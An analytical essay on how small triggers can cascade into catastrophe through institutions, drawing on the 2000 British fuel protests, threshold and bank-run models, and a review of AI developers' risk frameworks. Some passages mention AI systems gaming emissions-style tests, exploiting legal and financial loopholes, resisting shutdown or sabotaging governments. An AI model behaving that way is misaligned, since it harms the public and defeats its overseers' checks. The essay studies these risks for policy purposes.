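# Societal chain reactions: how one strategy could cause a catastrophe through human institutions

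## The idea that a catastrophe can spread through institutions

A societal chain reaction is a disaster in which a small event does great harm because of how people and organisations respond to it. In a bank run, for example, depositors hear that a bank may fail and withdraw their money, which causes it to fail. Most such episodes stay small. It is not known whether one could grow into a global disaster, or whether someone could start such a disaster on purpose. The British fuel protests of September 2000 are a useful first case because a few thousand people nearly brought a country of almost 60 million to a standstill, and researchers later worked out much of how this happened.

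### A week without petrol

On Thursday 7 September about 200 farmers and hauliers met at a livestock market in North Wales. Tax made up roughly three-quarters of the price of fuel, and French protesters had just won concessions by blockading refineries. According to *Explaining the Fuel Protests*, by Doherty, Paterson and colleagues, the meeting didn't have much of a plan. Somebody mentioned Stanlow, a Shell refinery in Cheshire, and a majority voted to go there at once. When they arrived, they had to use their mobile phones to find out which gate to block. About 150 people began the blockade.

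By Tuesday 12 September protesters had closed off six of the country's eight refineries, according to Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report*. Doherty and colleagues put the number of protesters at a few thousand, while *Mondeo Man and the Politics of Petrol* (Squires, 2022) gives a little over 2,500 without a source. The protesters physically blocked very little. At Stanlow the tractors and lorries left the road after six hours, but the fuel still stayed in because tanker drivers were reluctant to pass the pickets. According to Hansard (2000), the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament that the oil companies had logged 180 incidents of intimidation, though he put the number of arrests at about two. Another reason the fuel stayed in, according to Doherty and colleagues, is that the companies stood to gain from lower fuel duty and did little to get the tankers moving; Shell gave the pickets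 coffee.

Upton and Nuttall (2013) describe the shortage day by day in *Fuel Panics*. Some filling stations in northern England ran out of fuel over the first weekend. By Monday 11 September most refineries and depots had effectively shut, and the government had taken emergency powers. A quarter of filling stations had closed by Tuesday (half, according to other accounts), and 90 per cent had closed by Wednesday, when deliveries fell below 4 per cent of normal.

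On Wednesday the shortage also disrupted other services and food supplies. Hospitals began to cancel non-urgent operations, and the National Health Service went on "red alert" for the first time in 11 years. Postal deliveries stopped and schools closed in many areas. Panic buying spread to groceries, and Tesco and Sainsbury's introduced rationing. Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report cont'd* attributes the food shortage both to lorries not getting through and to people buying more than usual when they saw empty shelves.

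Drivers' own buying appears to have worsened the petrol shortage. Upton and Nuttall estimate that if deliveries had stopped and people had gone on buying as usual, half of the standalone stations would have closed after five days. In fact, 90 per cent of all stations closed within two. The comparison is rough, because they had tank sizes for only four stations and deliveries in the north had begun to fail before that Monday. Storage capacity provides stronger evidence. On their figures, Britain's vehicles could hold about 1.9 billion litres and its filling stations about 620 million. If every vehicle's tank had been half full, filling them all would have taken about 950 million litres, far more than the stations could hold.

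Chatterjee and Lyons, in *Coping with a Crisis*, surveyed car users straight after the crisis. Only 15 per cent of respondents had begun the crisis week with less than half a tank. The respondents were self-selected, so the figure is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with drivers having filled up over the weekend. A newspaper poll they cite found that 29 per cent of motorists ran so low that they had to stop driving. Meanwhile, a good deal of petrol was probably in the cars of people who did not yet need it.

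Much the same thing happened in September 2021 without a blockade. S&P Global (2021) reported that sales per filling station doubled the day after news broke that a small number of pumps had run dry because of a shortage of tanker drivers; at one point up to two-thirds of British filling stations had no fuel. Drivers don't have to be foolish to behave this way. Hallsworth and Tolley argue in *Urban Hysteria & Panic in the Streets* that game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, clearly explains the hoarding in 2000. A driver who expects everyone else to fill up today has good reason to fill up first, and everyone else can reason the same way.

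That reasoning makes the forecourt an **institution**, which from here on means an organisation or rule-governed practice that works because people expect others to keep to it. Banks, currencies, courts and chains of command are institutions too. Filling stations can run on small stocks because drivers usually buy fuel when their tanks are low. Once drivers stop expecting that of each other, the stocks are far too small. The picket at Stanlow was the **trigger**, the first event, and it was tiny compared with the harm that followed. It started a **cascade**, a spread in which each failure or change of behaviour makes the next more likely. When one station closed, its customers went to the next one, and the queue there emptied it.

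Fuel supply and road transport also show **interdependence**, which means that each needs the other to work. Lorries run on diesel, and filling stations get their diesel by lorry. Hospitals and schools depended on fuel, and that was enough for the disruption to spread to them, even though the fuel supply did not depend on them.

**Containment** is whatever stops a cascade from spreading, and in September 2000 it was piecemeal. The government sent fuel to 298 priority stations, but its list was poor. The opposition's Ann Widdecombe told the Commons that it dated from the Gulf War and that many of the stations on it had closed or were inadequate, and Straw conceded some inaccuracies. Still, Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report final and conclusion* notes that cash vans had priority and that the banks reported no serious interruption. On the Wednesday night, union officials spent five hours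 persuading drivers at Grangemouth, in Scotland, to go back to work in convoys, with two or three people to a cab. The Stanlow pickets decided to stop the same night, probably independently. The damage had gone far beyond anything they expected, and newspapers that had backed them were calling for an end to the protest.

By Saturday deliveries were at 135 per cent of normal. Dillon (2000) reported in *Britain back to normal 'in two weeks' again* that suppliers had warned full recovery might take two weeks, and that about 100 schools in West Yorkshire were due to stay shut into the following week. The Institute of Directors put the cost at £1 billion. Car makers had been within a week of shutting down.

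### Four links between a trigger and a catastrophe

For a catastrophe to come about in this way, four things must happen: a trigger succeeds, its effects spread, containment fails, and the result is a lasting catastrophe. The fuel protests are strong evidence that the first two can happen, and quickly. Containment failed for a few days and then worked. The protests provide almost no evidence about the last step, because a week of disruption is far less severe than the ruin of a civilisation.

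It is easy to slide from one link to the next. Somebody who has shown that a rumour can empty the forecourts has not shown that soldiers cannot refill them, still less that a country which went without for months would never recover. Written as probabilities, with the upright bar meaning "given that", the claim is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(trigger) × P(spread | trigger) × P(containment fails | trigger and spread) × P(lasting catastrophe | all three)

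Suppose, for illustration, that each factor is one in ten. Their product is one in ten thousand, and proof that the trigger always works would raise it only to one in a thousand. But each factor is conditional on the ones before it, and a single weakness can raise several of them together. Small stocks, for example, make a shortage spread faster and leave officials less time to stop it. Anyone who estimates each factor from ordinary conditions and then multiplies will underestimate the risk in the cases that matter most.

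Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the process of extinction into three layers: how a disaster starts, how it reaches global scale, and how it reaches everyone. They call the defences at these layers prevention, response and resilience. In a societal chain reaction, the trigger belongs to the first layer. Spread and failed containment belong to the second, because containment stops a local disaster from becoming global. The lasting catastrophe belongs mostly to the third, though the fit is loose, since a catastrophe can be permanent without killing everyone.

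It seems especially hard for a cascade through institutions to reach everyone. A banking collapse does little direct harm to a family that grows its own food and keeps no money in a bank. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best withstand global disasters, found that isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation help most often. It covered nuclear war, pandemics, cyberattacks and other physical or technical shocks, but self-sufficiency ought to help against a failure of distant institutions too. But even Australia, which did well across the widest range of scenarios, would need continued trade and cooperation. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unclear how plausible even nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction. A cascade that begins with people's behaviour would have to do at least as much damage as those, or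 bring them about.

### How much harm, and where it comes from

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) defines a global catastrophe as a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. It offers the death of a tenth or more of the human population, which today would be more than 800 million people, as a guide to size rather than a strict threshold.

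An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition close to the philosopher Toby Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020). A tyranny that could never be overthrown might count, even if it killed few people. Arnscheidt and colleagues prefer to avoid the term because applying it requires judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction. They refer instead to extinction and to collapse, which they define as a rapid change to a state where the global system can no longer provide for the material needs of most humans. It is unclear whether people could rebuild after a collapse. Earlier generations have used up most of the easily reached fossil fuels, though survivors could salvage metal from the ruins of cities. Whether the word "lasting" in the fourth link applies depends on questions like these, which records of week-long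 disruptions cannot answer.

Arnscheidt and colleagues also object to an old habit in the study of global catastrophe of equating the risk with the hazard, such as an asteroid or climate change. They define a hazard as the immediate event or process that could lead to harm, vulnerability as the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces, and amplification as the process that turns a hazard into a catastrophe. In Britain in 2000, the hazard was a picket at some refinery gates, and the vulnerability was a network of around 50 depots serving petrol stations that relied on frequent deliveries.

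They argue that the global system creates much of its own vulnerability, because economies have become more connected, less varied, and more reliant on technology that no single person fully understands. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a firm that holds less stock saves money in ordinary years but leaves other people more exposed in a crisis. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but any fall brings down all hundred.

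The ladders also show that connection prevents many small disasters, because places with plenty can make up a shortfall elsewhere, even though it makes a large disaster possible. The case that this balance has become more dangerous rests mainly on reasoning and on examples such as the *Ever Given*, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The blockage is an example of amplification, but the harm it caused was many orders of magnitude smaller than a global catastrophe.

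### An accident, a slow weakening or a plan

The same four links can describe three different claims. One is that such a catastrophe could happen by accident, as the 2021 shortage did. Another is that weakness builds up slowly until a small shock is enough to cause a catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues take up such a model from Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in which slow stresses destabilise a system and a trigger then pushes it out of its normal state. On this view, the particular trigger matters little, because a weak enough system will eventually meet one.

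The boldest of the three claims is that one actor could cause a catastrophe with a single strategy, by starting a cascade that others then carry on. The main question below is whether a government, a small group or an AI system could do this. This claim is harder to establish than the other two. An accident needs to happen only once, somewhere, for any reason. A planner has to predict how a great many strangers will react and how officials will respond to them, which is more than someone using a weapon has to predict. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that a focus on systems can obscure the role of human agency, so their framework helps to explain why a society might be fragile, but not whether anyone could exploit that fragility at will.

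The September 2000 protests were at most partly planned. Doherty and colleagues call the decision to go to Stanlow spontaneous, though they think its leaders understood supply chains and expected a squeeze, though not one on that scale. In November some of the same people tried again, with a national organisation and a date announced 60 days ahead. By then the army had trained up to 1,000 tanker drivers, the police controlled the route and speed of the protest convoy, and the Chancellor had made small tax concessions to hauliers. Organisers had talked of 500,000 people in Hyde Park, but only about 500 walked there.

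One failure does not show that planning is useless. The organisers had quarrelled, the weather was dreadful, and the government had two months to prepare, which a secret plan would not have allowed. A hostile planner would also lack the restraint of the September protesters, who let emergency supplies through and went home when they saw what they had done. But those protesters had public sympathy, patient police and oil companies that were in no hurry to remove them. Someone who openly wanted a catastrophe could not count on any of these, and so would have to hide the aim from the people whose cooperation the cascade required.

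## How this differs from the threat posed by a weapon

Most planning against deliberate catastrophe starts from weapons. A **threat model** is a step-by-step account of how a particular kind of harm could happen. In a **weapon threat model**, the harm comes from the physical, biological or digital effect of something that an attacker acquires and uses. Typically, the attacker decides to do harm, acquires a weapon and delivers it to a target, where its effect kills people.

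### The same six steps, with a weapon and without one

Police and intelligence services can watch a group that wants a nuclear bomb for signs of what it intends. They have the most to look for when the group tries to acquire the bomb. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company behind ChatGPT uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, says that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that a builder also needs fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. Inspectors can weigh fissile material, and governments can license the equipment. To deliver the bomb, the group has to get a heavy, radioactive object past borders and detectors. Physicists can estimate the effect from the size of the bomb, and planners can then use a population map to estimate casualties, which shelters and medical care may reduce.

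Defenders can also test such a plan one stage at a time. To find out whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, OpenAI tests it on five stages, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen, with questions on tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. These questions can test the model's laboratory advice without anyone releasing a pathogen. Because the attacker needs every stage to work, one strong barrier can be enough to stop the attack.

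A government, a firm, a movement or one person with a following could start a cascade. Their intent is hard to judge because the first step may be legal and look like ordinary politics or trade. On the first morning, farmers picketing a refinery to ruin the country would do the same thing as farmers who only wanted cheaper fuel. The actor may not need to acquire anything, either. The Stanlow pickets brought tractors, lorries and mobile phones, which no government could sensibly have kept from them.

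In a societal chain reaction, the harm is spread by people other than those who started it. During the fuel protests of September 2000, pickets stopped fuel from leaving the refineries, but motorists spread the shortage from one filling station to the next, so the protesters had little control over where it went or when it stopped. The size of the effect also depends on the circumstances, whereas a bomb of a given design releases much the same energy wherever it goes off. The September protests caused a national emergency, but much the same movement achieved very little that November, when the government was ready for it.

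Any deaths come late and indirectly. If a patient dies after a hospital has postponed an operation, the records will probably give the illness as the cause. In the fuel shortage of 2000, the pickets, the tanker drivers, the oil companies and the motorists could each blame the others with some truth. This makes deterrence harder, because a government that threatens to punish whoever starts a cascade must not only identify that person, as it would a bomber, but also show that the rest followed from that person's act. The attacker usually lives in the same economy as the victims and may suffer too, as Britain found in 1914 when its economic warfare against Germany began to hurt British interests. Fear of this would restrain an actor with a lot to lose, but not one who had miscalculated or did not care.

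| Step | Weapon | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Usually needs unusual skills, money or equipment | Needs other people to react |
| Intent | Preparations may give it away | The opening act may be legal and look like politics or trade |
| Acquisition | Often involves material that inspectors can count | May involve no material at all |
| Delivery | The attacker carries it out | Other people carry it out, for reasons of their own |
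| Effect | Depends mostly on the weapon | Depends mostly on the state of the society |
| Casualties | Mostly direct | Mostly indirect, with blame spread over many people |

The two categories in the table overlap more than they appear to. Malicious software is a weapon under this definition, yet an attacker can copy it for free. An engineered disease spreads from person to person, and how many people it kills depends partly on hospitals and on whether people stay at home. Any large attack would probably also set off a cascade.

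A societal chain reaction depends on other people changing what they do, whereas a bomb could kill thousands of people even if everyone else carried on as usual. During the British fuel protests of September 2000, few filling stations would have run dry if tanker drivers had gone past the pickets and motorists had bought fuel at their normal rate.

### What an observer learns from 20 attempts

The difference matters a good deal for testing and forecasting, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that one attempt with some weapon has a 50 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, and one attempt to start some cascade has a 1 per cent chance of killing 500,000. A failed attempt kills nobody. The expected number of deaths, which is the average over very many attempts, is the same for both:

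Weapon: 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 deaths per attempt

Cascade: 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 deaths per attempt

Now let an observer watch 20 independent attempts of each kind. The chance of seeing at least one success is one minus the chance that all 20 fail:

Weapon: 1 − 0.5²⁰ ≈ 99.9999 per cent

Cascade: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

So the observer is almost certain to see the weapon work, but will probably never see the cascade succeed. The observer would need five attempts with the weapon and 299 with the cascade to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

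Suppose the observer then uses the record to estimate the average deaths per attempt, knowing how many people a success would kill. There is a 96 per cent chance that the weapon works between 6 and 14 times out of 20, which gives an estimate of 3,000 to 7,000 deaths, close enough to plan with. For the cascade, the estimate is zero if all 20 attempts fail. If one succeeds, the observer would infer a 5 per cent chance of success and estimate 25,000 deaths. The correct figure for the cascade is 5,000, which no result of 20 trials can give.

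Twenty failures are also weak evidence that a cascade is harmless, because one far worse than the weapon could produce the same record. If each attempt had a 14 per cent chance of success, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all 20 failed, and the expected toll would be 70,000 deaths per attempt, 14 times the figure for the weapon.

Forecasters have the same problem. Suppose one puts the chance of success at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. Their expected death tolls differ by a factor of ten, but 20 failures in a row favour the lower forecast by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing will happen can keep an excellent record for decades.

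History provides weaker evidence than this experiment. Nobody can work out a success rate, because a rumour that everyone ignores leaves little trace and so the failed attempts can't be counted. The attempts also aren't independent, because officials learn from the last one. Small cases are still useful evidence about the separate links. A regulator can learn a lot about how runs spread from a hundred minor bank runs, even if none of them ruined a country, but not much about the last link, lasting catastrophe.

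This does not show that cascades are as dangerous as weapons. The 1 per cent figure in the example is an assumption. If the real figure were one in a million, the 20 trials would most likely have the same results, so people who worry about cascades should be as cautious about their estimates as people who don't.

### Loopholes as hacks

If the trigger can be legal, it might be found in the rules themselves. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) extends the idea of hacking from computers to tax codes, markets and laws. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* describes a 2022 talk in which he defined a hack as a clever use of a system that its designers did not intend, and that defeats the system's rules at the expense of someone or something else in it. On this view, a tax loophole is a vulnerability, a tax avoidance strategy is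 an exploit, and tax accountants are hackers, as was the first ice hockey player to use a curved stick to lift the puck.

Schneier expects AI systems to find such loopholes faster and in greater numbers than people do. Someone could give a system the world's laws and financial data and tell it to maximise profit, and it might not need any bad intent to find loopholes. He recalls that Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. An AI told only to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick, and the company might never realise.

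He argued that a system can do this only if it has rules in a form that a computer can use, a goal, and feedback on how well it is doing. Tax and finance come closest to meeting these conditions, so he expected early trouble there. He thought the ambiguity of most other human rules would protect them in the near term. That protection looks weaker now that language models can work with laws written in ordinary prose.

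The threat of an AI finding loopholes in human rules resembles the threat of a cascade in some ways. There is no material to control, the act may be legal, and the authorities are slow. Schneier doubts that the American tax authority could deal with dozens of new loopholes at once, and he warns that an AI that found legal hacks of the financial system could upend markets faster than people could recover.

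Still, exploiting a rule is different from starting a cascade. A company that registers its ships in Panama to save tax gains whether or not anybody copies it. It also needs banks, courts and currencies to keep working, or the money it saves is worthless. It can measure its success by its tax bill, so a computer could test thousands of variations against the written rules and keep the best. Somebody trying to start a cascade fails unless strangers react, and no written rules set out how they will. A second attempt will also face people who remember the first.

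A loophole can therefore trigger a chain reaction, but it does not by itself make the harm spread. Harm might spread if so many firms used a loophole that a government could no longer pay its debts, or if traders who noticed a trick stopped trusting prices and all tried to sell. Schneier's warning about markets depends on such a step, but he gives no model or example of one.

The remedies differ too. Legislators can close a loophole by changing the rule. Schneier thinks AI will favour the defence in the long run because people will be able to use it to search laws and software for flaws before putting them into use. He sees the danger in the transition, while the old rules are still in force, and in loopholes that become too politically entrenched to close. A bank run offers no such flaw to correct, since depositors who withdraw their money are using the bank as intended. A government can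 instead change what depositors expect, for instance by guaranteeing their money.

### What the risk frameworks cover

Existing assessments of AI risk focus mostly on dangers that resemble weapons. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that works on national security, published a study on whether AI could cause human extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found this possible but extremely difficult. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more tangible to him than AI doom.

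All three of those routes end in a physical or biological effect. Focusing on such effects is reasonable in a study of extinction, because it would be very hard for a failure of institutions to reach everyone. But this focus leaves open whether such a failure could kill a tenth of humanity, or permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

AI companies have mostly organised their own rules around what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares the policies of 12 developers. The policies all use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. These thresholds work well for weapons, since a tester can check whether a model would help a beginner make a known pathogen, but they work badly for cascades, which depend much more on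 the condition of the society than on the model alone.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers a wider range of risks. In an example of the framework that the Code asks companies to write, METR (2025) counts a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably do widespread damage to people's health, safety, security or basic rights, or to "society at large". A cascade could easily count as damage to society at large. But an earlier METR example, based on the Code's third draft, lists four narrower risks: cyber offence, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.

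Harmful manipulation comes closest to a societal chain reaction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations and interference in elections. But the two overlap only partly, because a chain reaction can begin with true news, as it did in 2021 with the news that a few petrol pumps in Britain had run dry. A manipulation campaign can also change a million people's minds about an election without setting off a chain of failures.

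OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a danger of the same order as weapons. The first version of its framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion beside cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped it from version 2 in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

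Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet these criteria, and that many of its risks call for solutions at a "systemic or societal level". OpenAI deals with those risks through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

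A planned cascade would also be hard to fit to the same criteria. It might count as plausible, because someone can describe a causal path, and the worst cases would certainly be severe. Bank runs are centuries old, so a run would be "net new" only if AI made it larger, cheaper to cause or possible for new kinds of people to start. A cascade takes days or weeks to develop, which gives officials time to step in, so it would be irremediable only if containment failed. Nobody has a test that measures it.

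OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how it meets Californian and European requirements. The framework sets out three tiers of danger each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, though most of the tiers for loss of control are provisional. It sets out none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that watching how people use a model after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. That makes some sense, because the effect of a campaign depends on its audience, which laboratory tests don't include. But a company that monitors its users will see the messages they write with its model, and much less of how millions of other people respond.

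The same document's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from "a single incident". That wording would be hard to apply to a cascade like the fuel protests. The losses, which the Institute of Directors estimated at £1 billion, might meet the financial threshold, but they came from a very large number of separate decisions over more than a week, and lawyers could dispute whether these made up one incident.

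In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to develop its *Preparedness Framework* further, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security. OpenAI was still using the framework in September. Its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has sections on containing models, testing their alignment and preventing misuse.

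**Google DeepMind** goes further on manipulation than either OpenAI or Anthropic. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April and the latest it lists, sets a critical threshold for models able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google labels this threshold exploratory too, but recommends the same level of security for models that cross it as for those that cross its CBRN and cyber thresholds. The April version also added lower warning levels for CBRN risk and for a model's ability to act stealthily, but none for manipulation.

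A Google DeepMind representative told Axios for its article *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the company had developed new tests of manipulation that involve human participants. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a model from October, gives manipulation its own threat models, threshold assessment and external testing, alongside CBRN and cybersecurity. However, it places its evaluations of safeguards against misuse only under headings for cybersecurity and for CBRN or chemical and biological harm. Persuasion experiments, described in a later section, can show whether people who talk to a model change their minds, which is a separate question from whether other people then react to them.

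Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion in version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. The threshold for automated research also mentions rapid disruption to the balance of power between countries, and an AI that sabotaged a government from within might come under the threshold for misaligned AI. The policy's definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which describes a global cascade fairly well. If a person used a model to set off a cascade through banks or elections, the harm could therefore fit that definition even if the model had crossed none of the four thresholds.

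### Whether to concentrate on weapons

The main argument for putting weapons first is that a company can act on what its tests find. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That finding required stronger safeguards. No comparable test can show whether a model has become able to start a bank run.

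Safeguards against weapons also interfere less with legitimate activity. Few people have an innocent need for detailed help with a nerve agent. A company that tried to block every possible trigger of a cascade would have to refuse help with protests, critical journalism and bets against a firm's shares. Nearly all of these are harmless, and societies need many of them. A vague rule against destabilising society would also help any government that wanted to silence its critics.

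But how easily a danger can be measured has little to do with how large it is. In the invented example, an agency that relied on its 20 observations would most likely spend its whole budget on the weapon, even though the expected harm was equal. The thresholds for weapons are also less exact than they sound. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed one, so it asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe. If a well-reasoned argument is acceptable for weapons where measurement falls short, it should probably be acceptable for cascades too.

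Putting weapons first still seems right for a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company controls the model but little else that determines the size of a cascade. The same priority would be a mistake for a government, which can strengthen containment without knowing who might attack, how likely they are to succeed, or whether there is an attacker at all. For example, an up-to-date list of priority filling stations would have helped in September 2000 no matter what had stopped the tankers.

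## Mathematical models of how behaviour spreads among people

During the British fuel shortage of September 2000, it made sense for a driver to fill up early if enough other drivers were doing the same. Social scientists have modelled choices like this mathematically since the 1970s. Their models mostly concern spread, the second of the four links between a trigger and a catastrophe. They explain how a small trigger can have a very large effect, and give some idea of how much someone would have to know to produce that effect on purpose.

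### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a **threshold**, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. The threshold reflects everything that affects the person's decision, such as anger or fear of arrest. Someone with a threshold of 0 will break a window even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 99 will join only after everyone else has.

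Suppose that the square holds one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by another person with threshold 2, the first person would still break the window, but the riot would end there because nobody else would join a single rioter.

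The average threshold in the two crowds differs by a hundredth of a point, but Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among "solid citizens". It is therefore risky to infer what people wanted from what the crowd did.

One equation covers every case. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then:

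r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined. Sudden jumps also happen when thresholds follow a bell curve, which is more realistic than one person at each number. Granovetter tried this with an average threshold of 25. When the thresholds were close to the average, only a few people rioted. As he increased the standard deviation, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed 12.2.

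Chance affects the outcome even if the population stays the same. Granovetter imagined drawing random crowds of 100 from a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of such crowds contain nobody who will start a riot, and another 14 per cent contain one person who will start and nobody who will follow. So about half the time there is at most one rioter, but on another night the same city can have a serious riot. Even somebody who knew every threshold in the city could not be sure what a particular crowd would do.

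Friendships also make the size of a riot harder to predict. Granovetter's team ran simulations in which people gave more weight to what their friends did than to what strangers did. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result fell from 100 rioters to one. In the crowd with the gap in its thresholds, friendship seldom raised the number of rioters above five or ten.

### Adding a little randomness

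Granovetter's people are unnaturally consistent. A person with threshold 2 will never join a single rioter, however long the two of them stand there. Michael Macy and Anna Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people make occasional exceptions. In their version, the probability that someone riots at a given step is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already rioting, and m measures how strictly people keep to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko mostly set m at 0.2, which makes people depart from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time. Someone with threshold 2 who sees one rioter then has a 45 per cent chance of joining at each step, so a one-point gap between L and the next person's threshold rarely stops a riot from growing for long. Someone with threshold 50 who sees one rioter has a chance of about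 one in 18,000.

Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness in individuals can make crowds easier to predict, contrary to what might be expected. They simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's tipping point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without randomness, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riot fizzled out in the rest. With randomness, practically every crowd was rioting within 25 steps. Crowds of 1,000 took only about 10 steps. Groups of 10 remained hard to predict, because small groups have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might bridge them by chance.

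This means that someone planning to start a riot in a large crowd already close to rioting would need to know only roughly how willing people are, not every threshold. But such a crowd hardly needs a planner, since sooner or later somebody will act out of character and start the riot anyway, which Macy and Evtushenko call "spontaneous instigation". Spontaneous instigation also happened in some less willing crowds, which would never have rioted without randomness, and there it made the outcome harder to predict. The result is better evidence that cascades can happen by accident than that someone could plan one.

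Macy and Evtushenko did not test these simulations on real crowds. The simulations also hold the thresholds fixed while the riot grows, but Granovetter points out that the arrival of a large police force can change what people stand to lose by joining.

### A run on a sound bank

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published what became the standard model of a bank run. Diamond (2007) gives a numerical example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*. A hundred depositors each put 1 into a bank, which invests the money in assets that will be worth 2 each later but only 1 each if the bank cashes them in early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about 1.81 to anyone who waits.

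The promise works as a kind of insurance. Depositors who need money early get 1.28, when they would have got only 1 by investing on their own, and the others accept 1.81 where they might have had 2. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank pays out 32. The remaining 68 doubles to 136, which gives the other 75 depositors 1.81 each. If n people withdraw, each person who waits will get:

2 × (100 − 1.28n) / (100 − n)

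| Number who withdraw now | Assets left | Later payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.00 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 36.00 | 1.44 |
| 56 | 28.32 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 27.04 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 10.40 | 0.69 |
| 79 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better only if that payment is more than 1.28, which requires n to be below 56.25. A depositor who expects 57 or more withdrawals should therefore withdraw too. If all depositors expect that, they all withdraw, and the bank runs out of money after paying 78 people in full. Its investments were sound, and it would have kept every promise if the 75 had waited. Chicago Booth's *Bank runs aren't madness* notes that a panic may be rational for each person in it even though it is irrational for the group.

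A run needs a large change in expectations, because at least 32 of the 75 people who could wait have to withdraw before the rest do better by joining them. Diamond argues that this takes something nearly all depositors see and believe the others see, such as a newspaper story. Even readers who know the story is wrong may withdraw, because they expect others to act on it. For the same reason, he thinks it sensible for a bank to have a large lobby, since passers-by who see a queue in the street might think a run has begun.

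Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the government guarantees 1.28 now or 1.81 later whatever anyone else does, people who can wait always do better by waiting. In the model, nobody runs, so the government never has to pay. People can believe its promise because it has the power to tax. A bank could instead stop paying after 25 withdrawals, which prevents runs just as well if exactly 25 people need money, but if 35 need it, ten of them go without.

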